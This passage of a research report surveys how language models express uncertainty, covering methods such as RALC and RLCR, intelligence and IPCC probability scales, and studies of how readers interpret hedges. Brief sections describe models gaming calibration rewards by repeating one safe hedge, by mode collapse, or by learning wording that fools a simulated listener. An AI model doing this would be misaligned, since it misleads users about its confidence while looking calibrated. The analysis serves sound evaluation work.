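The earliest methods aimed to make a model's stated confidence accurate. Damani and colleagues describe two from 2022. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in an answer, using its measured accuracy as the target. Mielke and colleagues used a separate program to estimate a chatbot's confidence, then trained the chatbot to write replies that matched the estimate. Both methods could correct an overconfident model, but neither accounted for how a listener would understand its words.

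Two methods from 2024 train models based on how a listener interprets their text. Band and colleagues trained a model using the forecasts that readers can make from its text, following their definition of linguistic calibration. In LACIE, by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, one model speaks and another listens, and the speaker's reward depends on how confident the listener takes it to be. In principle, such training can correct for anything in a text that affects the listener, including features missing from a list of hedges. For example, longer explanations made people more confident in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments without helping them recognise right answers. A speaker trained for the listener could learn to avoid that effect.

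### A distribution of readings for every phrase

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea without training the model. Its method, RALC, edits an answer after the model has written it. This is roughly the reverse of VOCAL, in which Duan and colleagues keep a model's words and change the values attached to them.

RALC describes how readers interpret a phrase with a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape:

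mean = α / (α + β)

concentration = α + β

variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (concentration + 1)

A high concentration means that readers agree. In the example above, "about even" has a concentration of 99 and "possible" one of about 2.7.

The method has a preparation stage and four steps for each answer:

1. To prepare, the researchers build a list of phrases. A language model works each phrase into 20 sentences that nobody can check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three small models then rate how confident each sentence sounds, three times each. This gives up to 180 ratings per phrase, to which the researchers fit a Beta distribution.
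2. RALC estimates the answering model's confidence. In the version that worked best, the model answers the question 20 times, and the program groups the answers by meaning. If 16 of them agree, α is 16 and β is 4, so the mean is 80%.
3. It corrects this mean with a formula fitted to questions with known answers: log-odds after = *w* × log-odds before + *b*. If *w* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, then 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. The concentration stays at 20.
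4. It picks the 30 phrases whose mean readings are closest to 67% and keeps the five whose whole distributions are closest to the corrected one.
5. A language model rewrites the answer with these five phrases as a guide.

Yeh and colleagues tested RALC on answers from five open models to multiple-choice questions (MMLU), reading comprehension questions (SQuAD 2.0) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They fitted the correction on 30% of the questions in each dataset and used the rest for testing. The table shows how much RALC reduced the wording's calibration error, averaged over the five models. In the diagonal cells, the correction and the test questions come from the same dataset.

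| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

The average reduction was 51% within a dataset and 44% across datasets, so most of the gain carried over. Sometimes a correction from another dataset did better than the dataset's own. Yeh and colleagues explain that a dataset yields a weak correction if the models are only slightly biased on it, and that a stronger correction from another dataset helps if the bias goes in the same direction. In such cases, the correction presumably does little more than make the models sound less sure.

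RALC also did better than asking the model to hedge when unsure. When the rewriting model was given the corrected distribution without any phrases, it preserved the content of the answers equally well but matched the intended confidence less closely, so the list of phrases does seem to help.

RALC's treatment of disagreement between readers is less convincing. Step 4 matches phrases to the spread of the corrected confidence, which is about 10 points in the example. Of two phrases with a mean reading of 67%, RALC would rank one with a spread of 10 points above one with a spread of 5. But the formula gives a lower squared error for the phrase with a spread of 5, because readers agree on it more. The 10-point spread also comes from the number of times the model answered the question, not from readers, and 40 answers would have given a smaller spread.

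The measure that Yeh and colleagues call *faithfulness* has a similar problem. It measures how much readers would have to change their minds on learning whether the answer was right, giving more weight to the change when readers agree. Elsewhere in this report, faithfulness compares the text with the model's internal confidence. Their measure rightly treats a wrong answer as worse if everyone took it to be certain, but it also favours vague phrases. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right and readers put it at 60% on average. The expected score is 0.49 if the concentration is 20 and 0.30 if it is 1, and lower is supposed to be better. Yeh and colleagues warn against using the measure as a training target. Their reported improvements of up to 66% in faithfulness are therefore weaker evidence than the reductions in calibration error.

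### Models in place of readers

In RALC's main evaluation, the three small models that rated the phrases on the list also judged how confident the rewritten answers sounded, and no people took part. If all three models misjudge how confident "possible" sounds, RALC chooses the word based on that error, and the evaluation counts the choice as a success.

Yeh and colleagues compared their three models with human ratings that Tao and colleagues had collected, and found a rank correlation of 0.85. But they also put human ratings from the same source into the models' instructions, so the check wasn't independent. A rank correlation can also be high even if the models read every phrase as ten points too high. It also doesn't show that the models disagree with each other as much as people do, which matters for a method that relies on the spread of readings. In Belem and colleagues' experiments,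 models' readings were much more concentrated than people's.

Under the instructions, the models also had to rate unhedged answers close to 100. Most answers were unhedged before RALC rewrote them, so the size of the improvement depends partly on the assumption that people read such answers as nearly certain. That is plausible, given how readily people rely on unhedged answers, but they might read them as 85% or 90% certain, in which case the evaluation overstates the original error.

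Using a simulated listener to train a speaker is riskier than using it to evaluate one, because the speaker can learn wording that works only on that listener. Developers can check for this by showing the speaker's text to people who had no part in the training and asking how probable they think each answer is.

### One safe phrase for everything

A model can also become better calibrated by writing "likely" after every claim, without learning which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose half of its answers have a 90% chance of being right and the other half have a 50% chance. If readers take "likely" to mean 70%, the model's calibration error is zero.

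RLCR's reward is only slightly higher for a model that tells the two groups apart. Stating 90% and 50% where they apply earns 0.53 on average, while stating 70% every time earns 0.49. A model may therefore learn to state 70% every time if the groups are hard to distinguish.

The model that Damani and colleagues trained did better than that, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA. However, the token probabilities of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward already had an AUROC of 0.72 there, so on those questions RLCR mainly taught the model to state in words what its token probabilities could already show. On the other datasets, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the token probabilities did (0.68 compared with 0.60), which is better evidence that its self-knowledge improved.

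A model is more likely to overuse a few hedges when a developer trains its wording directly. Reinforcement learning is prone to *mode collapse*, in which a model settles on a few outputs that reliably earn a reward, and measures of faithfulness don't penalise a model for repeating the same hedge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for first training a model to express its uncertainty in numbers, then turning the numbers into hedges in a separate step. The separate step also lets users choose a style without retraining the model.

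In their training, the model attaches a confidence to every sentence, and the main reward depends on how well these figures match its internal confidence, estimated by repeated sampling. The model also predicts what share of its figures will match. The accuracy of this prediction is

*Z* = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

If a response matches better than the average of the model's attempts at the same question, the training multiplies its advantage on this reward by 1 + *Z*. The factor is 2 if the model perfectly predicts the share of its figures that match. If it predicts 90% when only half match, *Z* is 0.84 and the factor is 1.84, so this poor prediction lowers the weight by only 8%.

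Liu and colleagues report that this improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, with gains on ten tasks after training on a single dataset. The models also became better at judging their own performance, so the method addresses self-knowledge more directly than a reward for calibration alone. Human judges rated how varied, natural, helpful and suitable the hedges were, and preferred the method's wording to the strongest alternative in 96% of comparisons on average. High ratings on these qualities don't guarantee that readers can tell which answers are wrong.

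## Fixed scales, numbers and words used together

A hospital that buys a chatbot usually can't retrain it but can decide what form its answers take. The hospital might give its doctors a table defining each probability word, ask the chatbot for percentages, or have it put a number next to each probability word. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, but intelligence agencies and climate scientists later adopted official scales, and psychologists have tested whether readers follow them.

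### Two official meanings of "likely"

US intelligence analysts use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a different scale, set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

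| Wording | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance / exceptionally unlikely | 1–5% | 0–1% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report but "about as likely as not" in an IPCC climate report. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so everything that is "very likely" is also "likely". The middle of its range for "likely" is 83%, compared with 67.5% on the intelligence scale. Suppose a doctor is told that a patient "likely" has a disease, and she starts treatment only if the probability is at least 75%. If she takes the middle of the range as her estimate, she would treat the patient under the IPCC's scale but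 order another test under the intelligence scale.

Neither scale separates small risks well. On the intelligence scale, "almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%. If 100,000 people take a drug, a side effect described that way could affect 1,000 of them or 5,000. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers both one in a hundred and one in a million.

The IPCC and ODNI both distinguish how probable something is from how good the evidence is. Someone tossing an ordinary coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who has heard one rumour for an event and one against it might also say 50%, but with low confidence. For the IPCC, Mastrandrea and colleagues define five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", and warn readers not to interpret them as probabilities. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because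 readers may confuse the two. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, reports criticism that IPCC authors applied the system inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between its scales remain unclear.

### Whether readers follow a scale

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which 223 volunteers read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them with altered wording. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the lowest, highest and most likely probability they thought the IPCC authors had in mind. One group had no guidance, another could open the IPCC's table at any time, and two more saw a range of numbers next to each probability word.

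Of the 65 people without guidance, only two gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely within the official one, and five did so for "likely". Of the 67 who could open the table, four did so for "very likely" and 11 for "likely". This is a strict test, since a reader who takes "very likely" to mean 85% to 95% fails it. But people's single best estimates were usually outside the official ranges too, and closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

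Putting the numbers next to the words worked better than putting them in a separate table. Wintle and colleagues describe a later experiment by Budescu's group in which people's best estimates fell within the IPCC's range 21% of the time with no guidance, 19% with a table and 30% with the range in the sentence. In another experiment, people opened a linked table only about one time in eight. When the group extended the research to 24 countries, most readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University. For the most extreme words, adding numbers doubled the share of readings that matched the guidelines, but few had matched without them.

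Wintle and colleagues tested the intelligence scale on 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Each participant read eight statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats. Some saw only the words, some could click a link to the table, and some could hover over a word to see its range. The rest saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

Participants gave a range for each statement as well as a best estimate. Wintle and colleagues compared the ranges with the official ones using

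overlap = length shared by the two ranges / total length they cover

For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, her range shares 10 percentage points with the official one. Together the two ranges cover 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range | Best estimates outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% | 41% |
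| Link to a table | 39% | 64% | 36% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 18% |

Putting the official range in brackets cut the share of estimates outside it by more than half, but almost one in five still missed the range even though it was in the sentence. The table and hovering formats helped little, mainly because fewer than half of the participants looked at the guidance even once. Those who did had an average overlap of only 44% for the table and 49% for hovering, but they hadn't looked every time.

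The overlap figures understate how well readers' interpretations match the scale. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60% to 70% is entirely within the official 55% to 80%, but her overlap is only 40% because her range is narrower. Readers' best estimates are easier to interpret. Wintle and colleagues found that these averaged 73% for "likely", which is higher than the scale implies. They give the middle of the official range as 62.5%, but it is 67.5%, so the difference is about 5.5 points rather than 10.5.

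The intelligence scale did much better than the IPCC's in these experiments, even when readers had no guidance. Wintle and colleagues attribute this partly to the IPCC's overlapping ranges, which readers may find confusing. Another reason may be that the intelligence scale is closer to how people already use the words, which makes its definitions easier to follow. On average, people take "very likely" to mean about 85%, which is within the intelligence range of 80% to 95% but below the IPCC's minimum of 90%.

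These experiments asked readers what the writers meant, and the bracket format included the answer in the text. They don't show that readers would make better decisions with the numbers. A word may also distract from the number next to it. Knapp, Gardner and Woolf (2016) described the risks of a cancer treatment either with a word and a number, such as "common" followed by "up to 1 in 10", or with the number alone. People overestimated the risks either way, but much more when they saw the word. For small medical risks, a number alone may therefore be safer than a word with a number.

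### Why writers resist numbers

According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with using percentages to express uncertainty in two of its main product lines in 1976. Wintle and colleagues describe a longer trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, where Barnes had analysts add figures such as "1/10" to their probability words from 2004 to 2011. The analysts objected at first because readers might think the figures were scientific calculations. They later got used to the numbers, and Barnes reported that using them made the unit pay more attention to its judgments.

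Some analysts find even a scale of words too rigid. One writes in an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief that the official US scale is "restrictive and cumbersome" and that analysts seldom consult it. The piece also shows why a scale might be useful. Its author describes a customer who needs to know only that something is "likely, and more than probable", as if "likely" were the stronger word, but the directive gives both words the same range. The author also explains "quite unlikely" as less than 30%, which isn't a range on the scale.

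### Giving a model a scale

A developer can put a scale in a model's instructions and have the model write the matching percentage after each uncertainty word. This would reduce misreadings, but it wouldn't make the model's confidence more accurate. A doctor who trusts an overconfident model's "likely (80%)" would still overestimate the chance that the diagnosis is right.

The model also has to choose the right word from the scale. When Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 five phrases with defined ranges, it often kept using the same phrase when the evidence changed, so defining phrases in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will use them as defined.

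Even if the model follows the scale perfectly, some information is lost, because one word has to cover many probabilities. If the probabilities are spread evenly over a range and the reader always takes the middle, her typical error is

range width / √12

On the intelligence scale, "likely" covers a range of 25 percentage points, with a typical error of 7 points. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, readers' best estimates had a standard deviation of 13 points for "likely" and 21 points for "unlikely". A shared definition therefore causes less imprecision than disagreement between readers does, as long as readers adopt it.

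The loss is most noticeable at the boundaries. When a model's confidence rises from 79% to 81%, its word changes from "likely" to "very likely", and the midpoint of the word's range jumps from 67.5% to 87.5%. A doctor who reads each word as its midpoint and acts only above 75% would change her decision because of a two-point difference. Giving her the number as well as the word would avoid this.

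The number doesn't have to come from the model. Suppose a hospital checks 100 diagnoses that a model called "likely" and finds that 62 were right. A rough 95% interval for the accuracy behind the word is

0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100)

or about 52% to 72%. With 300 diagnoses and the same accuracy, the interval narrows to about 57% to 67%. The hospital's software could then add this range whenever the model writes "likely". This corrects for overconfidence as well as for misreading, which a scale in the prompt can't do. However, the accuracy behind a word often changes between subjects, so the hospital would need separate records for, say, drug interactions and rare diseases. It would also have to check them again whenever the developer updated the model.

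### The numbers that models write

Asking the model for a percentage is simpler and more common. Ulmer and colleagues examined 53 publications on how models state their uncertainty and found that 61% used numbers, while only 19% tried to work expressions of doubt naturally into the answer. Numbers are easy to extract and score, but many of these studies found them poorly calibrated.

One reason may be that some numbers are more common than others in models' training data. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages in several kinds of text. They found that 100% was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people who were absolutely certain. 50% was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. People also favour multiples of 5 and 10. A model's "100%" may therefore repeat a common phrase instead of reflecting the model's confidence.

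The evidence that models do this is modest. Percentages common in the texts also tended to be common in models' answers, but the correlations ranged from only 0.06 to 0.47, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the models had trained on those texts. Later training can also raise the numbers to the top of the scale, as the right-or-wrong reward apparently did in Damani and colleagues' experiment.

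The roles in a conversation also affect whether a model gives a number. Ulmer and colleagues put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models and had them play roles such as an employee who wants to impress a boss, a suspect facing an interrogator, or a citizen addressing a monarch. With no role, most models expressed uncertainty in either words or numbers, or not at all. In strict hierarchies, such as the one with the monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

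The models answered the same questions in each role, but how well their confidence matched their accuracy varied greatly between roles. Across the experiments, calibration errors reached 44 points. A hospital that tests a model's percentages with one prompt can't assume they will be equally accurate with another, so it needs to test the exact instructions its doctors will use.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

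A single percentage can't express how firm it is. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) proposes prompts to address this and distinguishes a model's uncertainty about which answer is right from its uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The ordinary coin involves only the first kind, while the event with two conflicting rumours involves both.

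*Imprecise probabilities* represent the second kind with a set of probabilities instead of one. The simplest version is a range with a lower and an upper limit. A model might assign 50% to the coin landing heads but 20% to 80% to the rumoured event. The wider range shows that the model has less evidence about the event.

A range is particularly useful when a question is ambiguous, such as where the composer of *The Dark Knight* soundtrack was born. If "the composer" means Hans Zimmer, "Germany" might have a 95% chance of being right, but if it means James Newton Howard, the chance is perhaps 1%. Giving each interpretation equal weight yields 48%, which makes the model look unsure of its facts. A range of 1% to 95% would suggest that the question itself needs clarifying.

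A range can also help a doctor decide whether to look for more evidence. Suppose her threshold for treatment is 75%. If a model puts the probability of a diagnosis at 78% to 84%, every value in the range supports treatment. If it gives 60% to 95%, the middle, 77.5%, is still above her threshold, but better evidence could change her decision. The middle might be all she needed if she had to choose immediately, but the width of the range would be more useful for deciding whether another test was worthwhile.

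Yang and colleagues report that their prompts made models' accounts of their uncertainty more faithful in several settings, including ambiguous questions. But ranges are harder to evaluate than single probabilities, because a model that always answers "0% to 100%" can never be wrong. A fair test therefore has to reward narrow ranges as well as accurate ones. It also has to check whether people use the width sensibly, since readers who reduce every range to its midpoint would gain nothing from the extra information.

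### Whether models should imitate human doubt

Ulmer and colleagues think models should follow human ways of expressing doubt more closely, which they call *anthropomimetic uncertainty*, from the Greek for "imitating humans". Their main argument against numbers is false precision. A model seldom has access to the actual probability that its answer is right, but a figure such as 83% looks calculated. People treat round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact, so they take "83%" to reflect more knowledge than "80%". Using a vague word can be more honest because it shows that the speaker's estimate is also vague.

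People seem to choose between words and numbers partly based on how precise their information is. In the first two experiments in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, participants tended to use words for doubts about their own knowledge and numbers for how often something happens, but the difference became much smaller when both kinds of uncertainty were equally precise. Precision seems to affect the choice more than the kind of uncertainty does.

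But a vague word doesn't tell the listener how vague the estimate is. "About 80%" and "60% to 90%" also avoid false precision, and they leave less room for misunderstanding. Although Mastrandrea and colleagues define an official set of words, they recommend that report authors give the probability range or the full distribution without the words when they have enough information. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that speakers tend to prefer words and listeners tend to prefer numbers. Someone who asks a chatbot for information is the listener, so a chatbot that copies what human speakers prefer may not serve her.

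Imitation could also reproduce human habits unrelated to doubt. People hedge more when they talk to a superior, and the experiment with bosses and monarchs shows that models can change how they express uncertainty in such situations even when the questions stay the same. Ulmer and colleagues want models to copy the consistency with which each person uses probability words, not every human habit, and to adapt to what the listener knows and how much risk she can accept. A model that always used "likely" for the same probability would have its own fixed vocabulary, which someone could publish as a table. The two sides therefore disagree less about consistency than about whether readers need to see the numbers.

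The best argument for a fixed vocabulary is that it makes a speaker's record easier to check. ODNI points out that clear wording lets reviewers judge later whether an assessment was accurate. If "likely" means 55% to 80%, a speaker whose "likely" claims come true 40% of the time has made a measurable mistake. Without an agreed meaning, the speaker can always claim to have meant something weaker.

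Words can imply a recommendation, an advantage that calibration doesn't measure. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that words convey this recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the opposite. A patient deciding whether to take a drug may welcome the recommendation. But the right choice also depends on how he feels about the side effects, so the model may have no basis for recommending one, and a number leaves the choice to him.

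Collins and Mandel also tested whether numbers make forecasters more credible. When a forecaster gave an event a low probability, numbers increased credibility if the forecast turned out to be inaccurate and reduced it if the forecast was accurate. For high-probability forecasts, numbers made no difference. Developers therefore shouldn't expect percentages to make people trust a model more in general.

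When someone will act on a claim and can later check it, the evidence favours giving a probability word and a numerical range in the same sentence, provided the range comes from the model's record on similar questions. In casual conversation, where little depends on whether "probably" means 60% or 75%, an ordinary word alone does less harm and sounds more natural.

Some doubts don't fit either format. Delacroix and colleagues distinguish gaps in knowledge, which more information could fill, from situations that people can legitimately interpret in different ways. Suppose a model reviews a student's essay on religious themes in a novel. It might give a probability that a sentence contains a grammatical error, but a 70% chance that the interpretation is culturally biased means little if teachers disagree about what counts as bias. Delacroix and colleagues suggest that the model mark such feedback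 as open to dispute and include questions that invite other views. They want teachers, doctors and other professionals to work out the wording together and revise it as they use it. They don't test whether this leads to better judgments, but their proposal identifies a real limit of probability scales, which are useful only when people agree on what would make a claim true.
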